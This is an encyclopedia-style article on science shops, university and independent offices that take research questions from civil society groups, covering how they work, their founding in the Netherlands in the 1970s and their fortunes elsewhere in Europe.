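# Science shops and other channels for research requests from civil society

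## What a science shop is and how a request becomes research

A science shop is an office, usually at a university, that takes research questions from community groups unable to pay for research. It finds students or staff to answer them, at little or no cost to the group. The first opened in the Netherlands in the 1970s. Others followed across Europe and on other continents, and many have since closed. Most of the questions come from civil society organisations, meaning voluntary groups outside government and business, such as residents' associations, patient groups and trade unions. Science shop staff use the word "client" for whoever brings a question.

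"Science shop" is a literal translation of the Dutch *wetenschapswinkel*. In *Science shops*, Henk Mulder (2025) points out that *wetenschap* covers the social sciences and humanities as well as the natural sciences. Mulder works at the science and engineering shop of the University of Groningen in the Netherlands. The university has run science shops since 1979. Philosophy students there have worked with a regional newspaper on concerns about using algorithms to select news, and midwives and students have looked for better ways to estimate blood loss during water births.

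### The definition

The usual definition, from the international science shop network Living Knowledge, is that a science shop "provides independent, participatory research support in response to concerns experienced by civil ...". SCIPAS, a project with 13 partners in nine countries, used the same wording in 2001, according to *Science Shops in Europe*.

"Independent" means that the client does not decide the result. Living Knowledge's *Working with clients or civil society partners* advises staff to warn clients at the start that the findings will become public even if they are unwelcome. Clients can normally negotiate a short embargo to prepare a response. Caring Doctors, a Dutch foundation that promotes plant-based food, asked Groningen's medical science shop what helps or hinders a more plant-based diet in nursing homes. A master's student collected questionnaires from 39 residents and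 22 staff members at eight homes. The plant-based food on offer already largely matched what residents wanted, and neither group seemed keen on change. This was probably not the answer the foundation had hoped for, but the University of Groningen's *Science Shop Report* (2026) published it.

"Participatory" refers to what the client contributes besides the question. For example, residents know when a smell is worst, and a patient group knows which complaints doctors dismiss. Living Knowledge's *How does a Science Shop work?* describes a two-way exchange in which ideas from society also feed into the research field. On the same page, the network explains that "in response to" rejects "science push", where researchers start from something they want to spread, and that "concerns" excludes questions of pure curiosity.

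Practice is looser than that. Hans Reddingius, who initiated the Groningen shops, argued for them by saying that ordinary people are curious too, and the University of Groningen's *The Science Shops, past and present* opens with a thank-you note for an answer about silverfish. Groningen also takes questions from individual residents, but the Living Knowledge network prefers organisations because a lone person can rarely put results to public use. The network lists three common conditions for accepting a request, and the early Dutch shops had similar rules. The question must have no commercial motive and the results must become public; the client must be able to use the results for its mission or the public good; and the client must lack the money or knowledge to get them otherwise. Staff apply the condition about money case by case.

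Science shops take commissions, but Living Knowledge's *Organisational forms* describes their work as non-commercial contract research, with commercial commissions going to a university's transfer bureau or business service centre. Most Dutch universities keep the two services separate, partly to avoid conflicts of interest, though the same professor may work for both.

Science communication mostly conveys finished results from researchers to the public. A science shop brings the public's questions to researchers, and Living Knowledge's *Science Shops* describes these questions as a "social demand" for knowledge. Citizen science is more similar to a science shop. In the projects that *Public Engagement* labels "contributory", scientists design the study and volunteers mainly collect samples and record data. In a science shop, the client supplies the question and a student usually gathers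 the data. Mulder still places science shops within citizen science, as the "consultancy" type in a classification by the geographer Muki Haklay, so the difference is who chooses the question, not whether the public takes part.

### Undone science

The sociology of science offers one reason why a university would need a special office for such questions. Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2010) use the term "undone science", in the paper *Undone Science*, for research that social movements or civil society organisations think worth doing but that institutions have left unfunded, incomplete or ignored. David Hess, one of the co-authors, had argued in 2007 that political and industrial elites set the agendas of public and private funders, and that research has become too complex and expensive to do without funders. Researchers therefore tend to work on questions that suit privileged groups. Residents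 who want to challenge a factory, for example, may find that nobody has done the study they need.

Hess presented this as a tendency with exceptions. Funders differ, elites disagree, and researchers can finish some projects without outside money. A student thesis is one such project, so a science shop can use it to take up a question that no funder wants. An earlier paper, *Science Studies and Activism* (Woodhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2002), cautioned that nobody can calculate the correct balance of research topics, or therefore prove that a given balance is wrong.

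Residents near refineries in California and Louisiana suspected that emissions were making them ill. Regulators measured general air quality with 24-hour samples taken every sixth day, a method poorly suited to detecting the short peaks in pollution when a plant flares gas or has an accident. Residents began taking their own samples over a few minutes when pollution was worst, using cheap devices known as buckets. Laboratories analysed these samples by the same federal method that regulators used, which gave the results some credibility. But the legal limits applied to averages over hours or years, and officials rejected any comparison between a bucket sample and a limit. A student thesis could have supplied the missing measurements, but changing the averaging periods in the limits would have required much more work.

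Frickel and colleagues describe other gaps that a request office would struggle to close. Environmental advocates argued that regulators could never test all the chlorinated chemicals in industry one by one, since there may be hundreds of thousands of them. Frickel and colleagues call this "undoable" science. At a British breast cancer charity, many supporters felt that lay people had no business telling scientists what to study. An office that waits for requests will not hear from people who think this way. Groningen's medical shop tries to counter this by making itself known to groups that often face exclusion or discrimination, according to *Science Shop for Medicine and Public Health* by UMCG, the university's medical centre.

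The idea of undone science also covers only part of what science shops do. In 2025 a small museum in the province of Drenthe asked Groningen where its 18-metre length of carved church panelling came from. Four art history students concluded that it dated from the nineteenth century, not the fifteenth as people had assumed, and traced it to a demolished church in East Germany. The museum had lacked the staff and expertise for the study, and no powerful interest had stood in the way.

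### Ten steps from question to evaluation

Mulder describes the work of Groningen's coordinators in ten steps. In an invented example that shows how the steps fit together, an allotment association beside a former railway yard wants to know whether its vegetables are safe to eat.

The first step is to find and solicit questions. The association might write in unprompted, or a coordinator might hear of the worry at a neighbourhood meeting. In the second step, the coordinator and the gardeners refine the question by discussing what set off the worry, what the gardeners grow, and what they would do with an answer. "Safe" turns out to cover three questions: whether washing the vegetables helps, who would have to pay for cleaning the soil, and how much lead the crops contain.

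The third step is preliminary research, in which the coordinator searches the literature and asks experts. This leads to a different response to each of the three matters. Public health guidance on washing vegetables already exists, so the gardeners get advice within days. Liability for old pollution is a legal question outside the shop's expertise, so the coordinator refers the association to a law clinic. Nobody has tested crops from these plots for lead, so that part becomes a project plan. Many shops would have refused to do the same tests for a property developer who wanted them kept confidential.

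Most requests may never get beyond this point. The science shop at Wageningen University & Research, the Dutch agricultural university, received 68 new requests in 2022. Staff answered 52 directly and held intake meetings for the other 16, and 11 new projects started that year. Counting only projects therefore leaves out much of what a science shop does.

In the fourth step, the coordinator looks for a supervisor and a course or thesis that suits the question. Requests rarely involve the right amount of work. Measuring lead in lettuce is routine laboratory work and not enough for a master's thesis, so a supervisor might add a comparison between the measurements and a model of how plants take up metals. Living Knowledge's *Working with students and researchers* describes a real project that was expanded this way. A client asked Groningen's chemistry shop to assess the risk of a large wind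 park next to a chemical storage site. The research group found the calculation too simple for a thesis and added a comparison with the risks of an equally large gas-fired power plant, including those from carbon dioxide. The student spent three months on the case and three on the theory.

Other questions are too big and need splitting. The Huize Aarde Foundation, for example, asked for help with a campaign on PFAS, a group of more than 10,000 long-lasting fluorine compounds. One Groningen student reviewed alternatives to PFAS in textiles, another reviewed the effects of PFAS on children's response to vaccines, and a third studied how regulation could prevent harmful substitutes.

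The fifth step is to recruit the student and, if necessary, find money, in this case for the laboratory tests. The sixth is the research itself, during which the coordinator oversees progress and keeps the student and client in touch. This contact can matter for reasons as simple as timing, since a student who is free in January will find the vegetable beds empty.

The seventh step turns the thesis into something the gardeners can use, perhaps two pages and a map of the plots. In the eighth, the coordinator helps them act on it, by changing what they plant or by taking the report to the municipality. The ninth is a search for follow-up work, such as tests at other allotments along the same line or a journal article. In the tenth, the student, the supervisor and the association evaluate the project with the coordinator. Mulder adds that the real process is more circular than the list. For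 example, an odd laboratory result may lead everyone to reconsider the wording of the question.

### Who does the work and who pays

At Groningen, students do most of the research, as part of a course or as a bachelor's or master's thesis, and academic staff supervise them. The coordinator mediates by rewording the question, finding a researcher and keeping researcher and client in contact. Each faculty pays its coordinators, and the central university pays for a chairperson and a communications officer. The client pays nothing, but some shops elsewhere ask clients who can afford it to cover part of the cost.

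Course credit keeps the expense down because the university already pays for nearly everything. The student has to write a thesis anyway, and the professor has to supervise one. The science shop mainly adds the coordinator's hours. Living Knowledge acknowledges that a real request takes a little more work to organise than a textbook case, which can become a problem when budgets shrink. Clients also have to wait. Danish organisations could not tell whether or when a student would take up their proposal, and some seem not to have brought urgent problems to the science shop for that reason. A project that would teach a student little and yield no academic publication may need outside funding.

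In May 2025 Mulder counted 11 staff members at Groningen who shared 3.5 full-time posts. About 150 students a year, some 3% of a year's students, contributed to around 100 questions, or nearly 30 for each full-time post.

The university's annual report for 2025 gives much larger totals of 709 students, 298 questions and 113 open-access publications. It also covers partner programmes, including a neighbourhood scheme with other colleges, the university's sustainability office and a student law clinic for questions about information technology. These programmes probably account for most of the gap. *Engaged Research through Science Shops in Europe* (Mulder, 2020), which also listed the neighbourhood scheme and the sustainability office, gave an earlier count of about 200 projects and 825 students a year. The figures of 150 students and 100 questions are the better guide to the capacity of the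 science shops themselves.

Even those figures are high for Europe. *Ensuring durability of community-university engagement in a challenging context* (Vargiu, Cocco and Ghibellini, 2019) reports a 2016 survey of the European members of Living Knowledge, which obtained usable answers from 20 of 65. The median shop ran five projects a year with 15.5 students. Because the shops chose whether to reply, the true median could be quite different.

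Wageningen relies more on paid staff. A university researcher leads each project, with students and outside advisers, and the work takes about a year, according to Wageningen University & Research's *What happens after you have submitted your research question?* In 2022 a project could cost up to €35,000, and the science shop had a budget of €424,000. A staff researcher can take on a larger question than a student can cover in one thesis, but each new project needs its own funding.

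### Where the office sits

A centralised science shop serves the whole university from one office. Outside groups know where to go, but the staff must work to maintain contacts in every faculty, and academics may see them as part of the bureaucracy. Decentralised shops sit inside faculties or departments. Groningen has five (science and engineering, medicine, education, languages and culture, and philosophy). It chose this form to keep coordinators close to the researchers and students they need. Faculty coordinators also tend to supervise more of the research. However, clients may not know whether their question belongs to chemistry or physics. Some universities combine the two forms, with one central front desk and contact people in the faculties.

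Other science shops operate outside universities, as non-profit organisations that pay researchers or interns from subsidies and other income. In the survey by Vargiu and colleagues, ten shops served a whole university, four worked with a single department and six stood outside universities. In slides from 2020, Mulder associates separate organisations with more work on putting results into practice. These shops avoid university bureaucracy, but they cannot count on having students who need a thesis topic, and losing a subsidy can leave them with no one to do the research.

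## The founding of the Dutch science shops, 1970 to 1980

The first science shops grew out of the Dutch student movement of the 1960s. Dutch universities had 12,000 students in 1936 and 122,000 in 1975, and a growing share came from middle-class and working-class families. In 1963 students founded a trade union, which campaigned on student grants and demanded a say in university decisions. According to *Bread, Cheese, and Expertise* (Farkas, 2002), a doctoral thesis based on thirteen months of fieldwork in the Netherlands, many students saw the universities as ivory towers that worked for business and cared little who else could use their knowledge.

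### Student protest and project education

In the late spring of 1969, students occupied buildings at Dutch universities and called for more democratic administration. In the science departments they also wanted courses on the social and ethical aspects of their subjects, and almost all universities allowed such courses on a trial basis to calm the protest. *Scientists and Social Responsibility in the Netherlands* (Rip and Boeker, 1975) describes how universities justified the courses with a clause of the Higher Education Act of 1960 that required them to promote a sense of social responsibility. The Socialist Party had insisted on the clause, and conservatives had let it pass because they expected it to have no effect, and it had none until 1969. However, the clause was a weak legal basis for a science shop because it did not make research for outside groups a task of the university.

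The new courses led to project education, in which students applied their subject to a concrete problem in society. Smit (2021) explains in *Utility spots* that chemistry departments adopted this first because chemists were especially aware of how closely their research was tied to industry. In March 1970 five students and two staff members at Utrecht proposed adding project education to the chemistry curriculum. The university took three years to approve their working group. Its members published a newspaper and debated the Vietnam War and the ethics of giving scientific information to the Suharto regime in Indonesia. The project eventually became the Utrecht chemistry science shop.

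Students also had more time for such projects than later generations, since a degree took seven years on average in the early 1970s.

The 1970 law on university governance gave these students some power. It replaced rule by professors with councils of senior and junior academics, students, and technical and administrative staff. Similar departmental councils decided on teaching, research and budgets. Some of the new councils took political positions, for example by offering scientific support to North Vietnam or turning down NATO grants. By 1975, Rip and Boeker had seen no essentially new research policy come from the councils. But Farkas credits the councils with helping to steer money towards science shops, and in Amsterdam the university council voted funds for one.

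### The Den Uyl government and the 1974 white paper

National politics moved in the same direction in 1973, when the Labour politician Joop den Uyl formed a progressive coalition whose motto was the spreading of power, knowledge and income. Boy Trip became the first full minister for science policy and in 1974 published a white paper that called for research to follow society's priorities. Smit calls this "external democratisation". The 1970 law had given students and junior staff a say inside the universities, and now people outside them were to have some influence on research as well.

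Critics asked who would represent the outside world. A student on the Leiden university council asked what Trip meant by "society". The question was reasonable because the proposed bodies for setting priorities had places for business and the state but none for trade unions, activist groups or consumer associations. The communist newspaper *De Waarheid* read the white paper as a plan to fit university research to the needs of large companies. The universities' joint council rejected any limit on the kinds of research universities might do.

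According to *Science Shops in Europe*, Trip welcomed proposals such as the science shops. But the white paper did not set up a place where a residents' association or a union branch could take a question. The founders of the shops wanted to provide one. They also objected that industry received a disproportionate share of the national research budget.

### Utrecht and Amsterdam

*Science Shops in Europe* names the Utrecht chemistry shop of 1973 as the first. One of its three authors, Loet Leydesdorff, helped found the chemistry shop at the University of Amsterdam, so the credit to Utrecht comes from a founder of its main rival. Still, Farkas heard conflicting accounts, and some put Amsterdam first. Utrecht University approved the project education group there in 1973, so the disagreement may be about when a student group working on questions from outside the university became a science shop.

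The earliest shops had almost no resources. Jan Weerdenburg, who left Utrecht to join the Amsterdam students, told Farkas that their science shop was at first a cardboard box of cards with the names of activist groups and their questions. The students carried it along when they visited scientists to ask for help. Groningen's chemistry shop began in a bicycle shed. Leydesdorff remembered a professor of astronomy who was delighted to go and fix a sundial for a man from the edge of Amsterdam. Before long about 40 questions were waiting, on matters such as indoor air and polluted soil, and the university council was debating which kinds of question to accept.

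In February 1977 the University of Amsterdam decided to draw up plans for an agency for socially relevant research. Without waiting for the plans, the students and staff behind the idea approached trade unions and environmental groups in March and listed questions that these groups might want answered. *The Amsterdam Science Shop* (Meertens and Nieman, 1979) reports that the university, faced with this outside support, accepted the group for a trial year. Founders at some other universities tried to win over their colleagues first. Amsterdam's approach gave the shop allies from the start, and a representative of the national trade union federation sat in on meetings of its daily board. *Science Shops in Europe* dates the university-wide shop to 1978, perhaps because the trial year ended then.

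The government objected almost at once. In August 1977 the newspaper *Trouw* reported that state secretary Klein thought the university had gone too far, and *de Volkskrant* reported that the university had to scrap the project. Smit, who cites both headlines, explains that passing on knowledge without commercial aims did not fit the official task of a university. Klein belonged to Den Uyl's Labour Party, and the Den Uyl cabinet, which had promised to spread knowledge, stayed on as caretaker until December 1977. In January 1980 The Christian Science Monitor's *Holland's unique 'science shops'* blamed the conservative government that replaced it, but that change of government can explain only part of the trouble.

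The next cabinet called the idea unworkable and blocked the money that the university council had set aside. It gave way in January 1979 and released 50,000 guilders, then about $25,000. That year Arie Pais, the education and science minister and a member of the right-wing liberal party VVD, formally opened the shop. He also wrote to the board of every Dutch university in support of science shops, arguing that universities should not neglect groups with little access to their knowledge. But in the same year he helped to present a policy paper that directed public research towards the needs of business, a shift that later weakened the shops.

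By January 1980 the *Monitor* counted 27 science shops in 12 cities, some of them outside universities. Living Knowledge's *History of Science Shops* reports that every Dutch university had one within ten years of the first shops being founded.

### How the Amsterdam shop handled a request

The Amsterdam shop occupied three rooms with a shopfront near the campus. In early 1980 it had two half-time paid staff and could call on about 50 volunteer scientists. It required that clients have no money to pay for the research, have no commercial aims and clearly benefit from the results. These three criteria were an early form of the usual conditions. Meertens and Nieman write that the shop applied the third criterion flexibly, since an answer might help others even if the client could do little with it.

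Other shops used criteria more politically. At one point the Utrecht chemistry shop required clients to use the results to organise people in the fight for a socialist society. Some in the movement objected that this asked too much of clients. Angela van Aalst, a secretary at the Nijmegen shop for fifteen years, told Farkas that staff there could always find a criterion to justify rejecting a group whose outlook they disliked.

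Amsterdam had a safeguard against this. Staff could not reject a client on their own, but had to propose the rejection to the general board. Twelve board members came from the university and twelve from "progressive groups" outside it, such as trade unions, environmental organisations and feminist groups. If the board disagreed with the rejection, the shop usually invited the client to explain the problem further. The safeguard probably helped unions more than groups that the board members would have found suspect.

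The shop advertised each accepted question in the university's weekly paper. If no student or staff member responded, someone from the shop's research committee approached people individually. Once a researcher agreed, the shop arranged a meeting with the client to refine the question. For example, Release, a welfare organisation, wanted a survey of migrant workers' housing throughout the Netherlands. After a few meetings it settled for a study of Turkish workers in one town, which two students completed as the final part of their course in human ecology.

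A letter signed by the university board confirmed each arrangement. The client and the researcher then kept in touch directly, and both filled in a questionnaire after the final report. Every two weeks the shop published all incoming requests and the progress of its projects in a newsletter, so that anyone involved could check what it was doing.

Meertens and Nieman admit that this describes the ideal. In practice, work on a question began only if a staff member volunteered to take it on. Many questions also spanned several disciplines, and some belonged to fields that Amsterdam did not cover. Students there could hardly study city noise, for instance, because the country's noise researchers worked elsewhere.

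The shop had received 326 questions by the time of the article, and had mediated 192 of them, nearly 60%, by "last September", probably September 1978. This was a high share for an office that depended on volunteers, but mediation could mean as little as informal advice, and the article does not give the number of completed studies or the outcome of the other questions.

Many of the questions were similar, so the shop concluded that it should stop treating each one separately and develop a coherent research policy. It began to group them under themes such as safety and health at work, energy, unemployment, housing and women's liberation. Meertens and Nieman expected this to be hard because the themes crossed disciplines and required experts whom the university might not have. They also warned that research on a general theme tends to lose its connection with the people who asked the original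 questions.

### Three early cases

The graphic workers' union came to the shop because members who printed newspapers with the letterflex process were getting skin and eye irritations. The government's labour inspector had said the process was harmless. Chemists at the University of Amsterdam studied it and concluded that the chemicals did damage workers' health. The manufacturer feared losing customers and gave full information about the materials. The inspector read the chemists' report and agreed, and working conditions changed.

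A large chocolate factory told its unions it would dismiss 60 workers. At a union's request, an economist examined management's arguments and found that the company was not doing so badly and that the arguments did not justify the dismissals. During the negotiations that followed, it became clear that management had withheld vital information from the union. The workers still lost their jobs, but gradually and on better terms.

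In the third case, a lawyer for inmates of the Amsterdam women's prison needed an air-conditioning expert for a lawsuit against the government. Nobody at the university would help, but the shop eventually found experts at a scientific institute who gave informal advice. The court ordered an investigation of the prison's air-conditioning, which Meertens and Nieman count as a victory for the prisoners. They do not report what the investigation found or whether the air in the cells improved.

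The accounts of all three outcomes come from Meertens and Nieman, who write as members of the shop and refer to "our clients". They published the article in *Science for the People*, the magazine of an American group of radical scientists, and had good reason to choose cases that would encourage its readers. They quote no client, employer or court record. The letterflex case is the most persuasive, because an official who had taken the opposite view changed his mind after reading the research. In the chocolate case, the union might have won better terms without the economist. Meertens and Nieman made only modest claims for the work as a whole, writing that the results had helped "to a limited extent" and that clients often needed further research. Leydesdorff and others later evaluated some of Amsterdam's work with trade unions in more detail.

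Most early shops probably kept poor records of what their work achieved. Van Aalst found that an old annual report from Nijmegen, which Farkas dates to 1974, described the research carefully but did not cover its results or its effect on clients.

### Serving clients or changing the university

The founders' aims partly explain this neglect of results. Some judged a science shop by how much it helped its clients, while others saw the clients' questions as a means of changing what universities taught and studied. In Amsterdam, according to Meertens and Nieman, the natural scientists mostly wanted to help clients, and those who hoped to change the university were mainly social scientists. Bas de Boer, who ran the Amsterdam shop, was a chemist, but told The Christian Science Monitor that the goal was a complete reorganisation of how universities did science and for whom.

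The case for reform was that many of the questions were similar. If the shop found one chemist for one union, the chemistry department would go on with its usual research, and the next union with a similar complaint would have to start again. A permanent research programme on dangerous substances at work could serve both unions and might prevent some of the harm. Those who put clients first could reply that the printers already had sore eyes and needed help immediately. A programme would take years to set up and, as Meertens and Nieman feared, might end up studying whatever interested academics.

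Helping clients was political, and the science shops differed in their aims. *Science shops* (Leydesdorff and Ward, 2005) contrasts Amsterdam, which tried to develop clients' questions into long-term university research policy, with Utrecht, where the founders took political action outside the university and wished to remain in opposition. This disagreement affected the choice between one central shop and separate shops in the departments. Some Amsterdam students opposed a central office because they feared that it would become an institution like any other and lose its ideals. Others feared that it would hand the university over to the trade unions. Supporters of departmental shops thought that scientists should join their clients' demonstrations, write letters and come along to meetings with local officials. De Boer argued for a central office on the practical ground that clients often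 arrive with a fixed idea of which discipline they need, and a specialist may not question it.

Working closely with clients also changed the research. Residents of Zandvoort, the seaside town that hosted the Dutch Grand Prix every year, suspected a link between the racing and aggressive behaviour by spectators. Criminologists decided that a full scientific study was impossible and unnecessary. They proposed some research on the public and the local police and a comparison with other towns that held races, which would be enough to draw conclusions about Zandvoort. Meertens and Nieman approved, because they thought a general look at several sides of a problem often served a client better than an exhaustive study of one. They also thought that clients gave students a reason to carry on when everybody else wanted to drop the project. Smit notes that some professors questioned the quality of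 such research or worried that it would crowd out fundamental work.

Another problem for the reformers was that clients took little part in the debate about reform. The founders had hoped that society, through its twelve seats on the board, would tell the university how to spend its research budget. Instead, most of the general political discussion was about university politics, and only the academics could follow it when it became ideological. Some clients enjoyed the fighting and others were astonished, but none felt able to join in. The shop had to persuade clients even to sit on the board.

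The science shop's main clients, trade unions and environmental groups, mostly had no position on science policy. When the shop asked the unions, it learned that only national bodies such as the trade union federation had one. These bodies held that people affected by science should have a say in its use, but a member of the unions' science policy group suggested that scientists should take responsibility for the decisions themselves.

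Clients did better with concrete matters. When the board discussed how to organise research on youth unemployment or noise, clients considered the decision important and felt they had something to contribute. The difficulty therefore came at least partly from how the academics framed the discussion, and the board set out to make it more relevant to clients. Even so, the reformers had made little progress by 1980. De Boer acknowledged that the shop's cases were still few compared with the university's total research.

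In the early 1980s some critics within the movement thought both sides were too fond of experts. They argued that "a counter-expert is still an expert", so a group that got help from a sympathetic chemist remained as dependent on science as before. Weerdenburg thought most of the founders did not share this worry. They had nothing against science and wanted more people to be able to use it and influence its research questions.

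### Institutes outside the universities

Other activists doubted that universities were the right place for this work. In the mid-1970s two associations of politically engaged scientists began to plan independent institutes for socially oriented research, known by their Dutch initials as IMGOs. The older association, the VWO, dated from 1946 and had spent much of its time on ethics and the dangers of nuclear weapons. Graduates of the student movement had founded the other, the BWA, in 1969 as a more openly anti-capitalist union of scientific workers. Both found Trip's white paper too timid, but Trip approved their plan. The universities were less enthusiastic because they wanted to keep research for society in-house.

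The *Monitor* reported that the science shops grew out of this proposal, which it dated to 1976. But the Utrecht shop and the cardboard box in Amsterdam were older, and Farkas is probably right to treat the institutes as a parallel effort. In 1978 a national foundation set up four of these institutes as an experiment, with ministry funding. The one in Zeeland, a province without a university, worked on regional development, energy and the environment. The Wageningen institute worked on agriculture, the Rotterdam institute on mental health and the Utrecht institute on health at work.

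The IMGOs wanted clients to have a say in both the choice of research question and how the research was done, though they did little research themselves. They mostly explained existing science to local groups, and Smit compares them to service bureaus. Because they did not belong to a university, they avoided the dispute over what universities should study, but they also had no students or permanent budget. The government never gave them long-term funding, and the institutes eventually merged with science shops or closed.

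## Science shops in the rest of Europe, 1980 to 2026

In the 1980s, students, academics and environmental activists opened science shops in Germany, France, Denmark and Belgium. Austria and the United Kingdom followed mostly in the 1990s, and Romania at the end of that decade. Germany had about 25 shops at its peak, but only three were still operating in 2004. France had about 15 at the end of the 1980s and none by 2004. Denmark never had many, but in 2004 it still had five, one at each major university.

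These figures come from *Science Shops in Europe*, the 2004 comparison by Corinna Fischer, Loet Leydesdorff and Malte Schophaus. They explain the differences between countries by four factors:

- **Civil society:** whether a country has independent groups that need research and can say what they need.
- **Political culture:** whether people expect a say in science and technology, and whether they have heard of science shops.
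- **Resources:** what money and staff a shop can get, and on what conditions.
- **Science policy:** whether the government wants researchers to work with voluntary groups or only with companies.

Science shops can struggle where few people belong to associations or know what a science shop is. In Spain, only a third of adults belonged to any association, and the term "science shop" was almost unknown.

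The evidence came from INTERACTS, an EU-funded project whose partners in Denmark, Germany, Austria, the United Kingdom, Romania and Spain interviewed science shop staff and policy makers and read policy documents. Fischer and colleagues found that civil society and political culture varied from country to country. The other two factors looked much the same everywhere, because money was short and governments mostly understood "science and society" as science and business. These findings imply that civil society and political culture explain most of the differences, but events in Denmark after 2004 make this doubtful.

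### Denmark

Denmark seemed the safest place for a science shop. The state had encouraged voluntary associations since the constitution of 1849, and the average adult belonged to 3.4 of them. A campaign against nuclear power had drawn the public into technical debates and helped end the government's plans for nuclear plants in 1985. Danes also developed the consensus conference, where ordinary citizens question experts about a new technology and write a joint report.

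The first Danish science shop opened in 1985 at the Technical University of Denmark (DTU). A year earlier, a trade union had asked the university how the skills and equipment of a closing shipyard might be used to save jobs. Nobody found a solution, but the request led to a discussion about giving such groups permanent access to the university. By the end of 1987 the shop had received 223 requests. Projects were finished or under way for 37% of them, and staff had forwarded another 27% to other organisations.

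*WP4 CASE STUDY Report* (Dorland and Jørgensen, 2016) covers the shop from its opening to its closure. It is partly an insider's account, because Michael Søgaard Jørgensen coordinated the shop for almost all of that time, though Jens Dorland had no earlier connection with it.

The shop's coordinator was an academic, whereas most Dutch shops employed administrators. If, say, several clients asked about organic food, the shop could start its own research and later offer a course. In the early 1990s the centre around the shop had 10 to 15 people. In 1995 it joined a new department because the rector warned that a small independent unit would be easy to close. But colleagues then came to see the research as the department's work and the shop as an extra.

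The shop also lost its allies in about 2000, when power at DTU passed from a senate to the rector. Students had held a quarter of the senate's seats, and several senators had supported the shop. A national law of 2003 made a similar change at other universities. From the mid-1990s academics had to publish to keep their jobs, so they had less time to supervise projects for outside groups. By 2003 the shop was down to a third of an associate professor's time and a half-time assistant, according to Sciences Citoyennes (2003), a French association that campaigns for public involvement in research.

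In 2009 the rector of the Technical University of Denmark (DTU) walked past the science shop's sign, was surprised that the shop still existed and demanded its closure. The vice-rector let the work continue inside the university's matchmaking unit on the condition that it gave up the name. In 2012 the remaining staff moved to Aalborg University, and DTU ended the service.

The shops at Roskilde and Copenhagen had already started accepting requests from companies and public authorities. At Copenhagen's social science shop, one or two student assistants apparently made this change in 2001, since there were no permanent staff to object. Danish universities later closed their shops or turned them into career centres and project markets, where organisations advertise topics but nobody helps them reword a question. In March 2026 the Living Knowledge Network's *European Partners* listed only one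 Danish organisation, a research centre at Aalborg whose contacts were the two former DTU staff.

Danish civil society was still active, although some people told Dorland and Jørgensen that volunteers had become harder to find. Others disagreed and thought the larger organisations had simply become more professional. The changes inside the universities are much better documented. A strong civil society probably helped the Danish shops to start, but it could not protect the one at DTU from a rector who had little interest in its work. Parliament had rejected a proposal on science shops in the 1980s, so each shop depended on its own university.

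### Germany

The German shops grew out of the environmental, peace and women's movements. Most of Germany's many associations were either small clubs for sport and leisure or large welfare organisations that worked closely with the state, so the protest groups were the shops' natural clients. But many of these groups distrusted academic science as a tool of those in power, and university staff often had little interest in working with them.

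The protest movements declined in the late 1980s and the 1990s, and their most successful organisations, such as Greenpeace and the Green Party, no longer needed the shops because they had built up their own expertise and contacts with research institutes. The welfare organisations could have replaced them as clients, but only the science shop in Bonn took much advantage of this.

*Science Shops in Europe* plausibly attributes the German closures to civil society and political culture, but which shops survived seems to have depended on money. The Technical University of Berlin paid the full cost of its shop, kubus, which advised on environmental questions. No other German shop had basic funding. The Bonn shop is independent of any university and earned money by selling career advice to people seeking social and environmental jobs. It became the largest science shop in Europe, with its own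 researchers and income from grants and paid services. Few others have managed to copy it, and its coordinator, Norbert Steinhaus, told Dorland and Jørgensen that it was probably not the best example for beginners.

Germany had 15 entries on the Living Knowledge Network's list in March 2026, more than any other country. Twelve have "science shop" or its German equivalent in their names, including Bonn, kubus, Dortmund, Tübingen and Potsdam. Two church-run colleges in Bochum and Cologne share a website, and the Leipzig shop belongs to a public workshop. The number of shops has probably recovered somewhat since 2004, but the earlier count may also have missed a few.

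### France and Belgium

France was not one of the six INTERACTS countries, and *Science Shops in Europe* does not explain the French closures separately. It attributes the decline across Europe to a turn towards entrepreneurship, privatisation and commercial research between 1985 and 1995. The French shops probably lost public funding in this period, but without a case study it is impossible to say how much their relations with civil society contributed to the closures.

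The French revival is more informative because two shops in the same region, in Lyon and Grenoble, started at the same time, both with money and advice from PERARES, an EU project that ran from 2010 to 2014. In Lyon, a federation of 11 higher education institutions set up the shop in its science and society department, with advice from Groningen staff. By 2014 the shop had one and a half posts and money for ten projects a year, with three years of funding from a national programme. It needed the money because French law required it to pay its master's students, whereas Dutch shops do not pay theirs.

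In Grenoble, the association ADReCA tried to serve all the local universities from outside. PERARES paid two employees for three years. But the universities did not adopt the idea, and students could not earn course credit for the projects, so few took part. By 2014 the association had found no new funding and was trying to restart with a different business model.

Access to students and a host institution can explain why Lyon did better, but civil society and national political culture hardly can. This comparison covers only two shops, and local personalities may have mattered too, but attempts elsewhere followed the same pattern. A researcher in Heraklion, on Crete, gave up on a science shop at a research centre that had no students. Two lecturers at the island's technical university later ran one without a separate budget, because their students had to write a final thesis anyway.

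The network's 2026 list includes shops called *boutique des sciences* in Lille, Montpellier and Nanterre, as well as the Lyon shop. ADReCA is also still listed, now under the name Contrevent. According to the Living Knowledge Network, a French-speaking network founded in 2015 brings together about twenty organisations in Europe, Africa and North America. France also has a national alliance for science and society, ALLISS, with working groups on funding, training and recognition for intermediaries. ALLISS presented its work at the international science shop conference in Gdańsk in July 2026, according to the Living Knowledge Network's *Research & Solidarity* (2026). The programme also included a poster from the Lyon shop on the different roles of an intermediary.

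Science shops also recovered in Belgium. The shops in Leuven and Ghent had closed by 2004, but new ones had opened in Antwerp and Brussels in 2003. All four cities appear on the 2026 list, and the Gdańsk programme included a talk on twenty years of the Flemish science shop network.

### Northern Ireland and Romania

The Nuffield Foundation, a British charity, supported the first British shops, one in Northern Ireland and one on Merseyside, to test whether the model could work more widely. They owed little to a protest movement. The Northern Ireland shop drew on the region's two universities. Most of its requests concerned social science, law or business, but Belfast residents also asked whether children could safely play near an old gasworks, and students took up the question.

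Turney and Irwin (1995), in *Creating the citizen scientist*, ask why so few British universities had followed. Alan Irwin, a sociologist, thought that the staff time required put them off and that a little government money would make a large difference. *Science Shops in Europe* instead emphasises politics. Conservative governments had praised volunteering but favoured business, and Labour gave voluntary groups more support after 1997. This change may explain later shops, such as the one that opened at Brunel University in London in 2002 with money from a fund for student volunteering, but not the Nuffield shops, which were already working under the Conservatives. The Merseyside shop, renamed Interchange, was still arranging projects with three Liverpool universities when Leydesdorff and Ward described it in 2005.

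Queen's University Belfast, one of the two universities behind the Northern Ireland shop, remains involved in the international network. It offered an online workshop with Technological University Dublin, probably in late 2025, on turning a real soil problem into a research question. The Living Knowledge Network's announcement mentions the university but not its science shop, so it is weak evidence about the shop.

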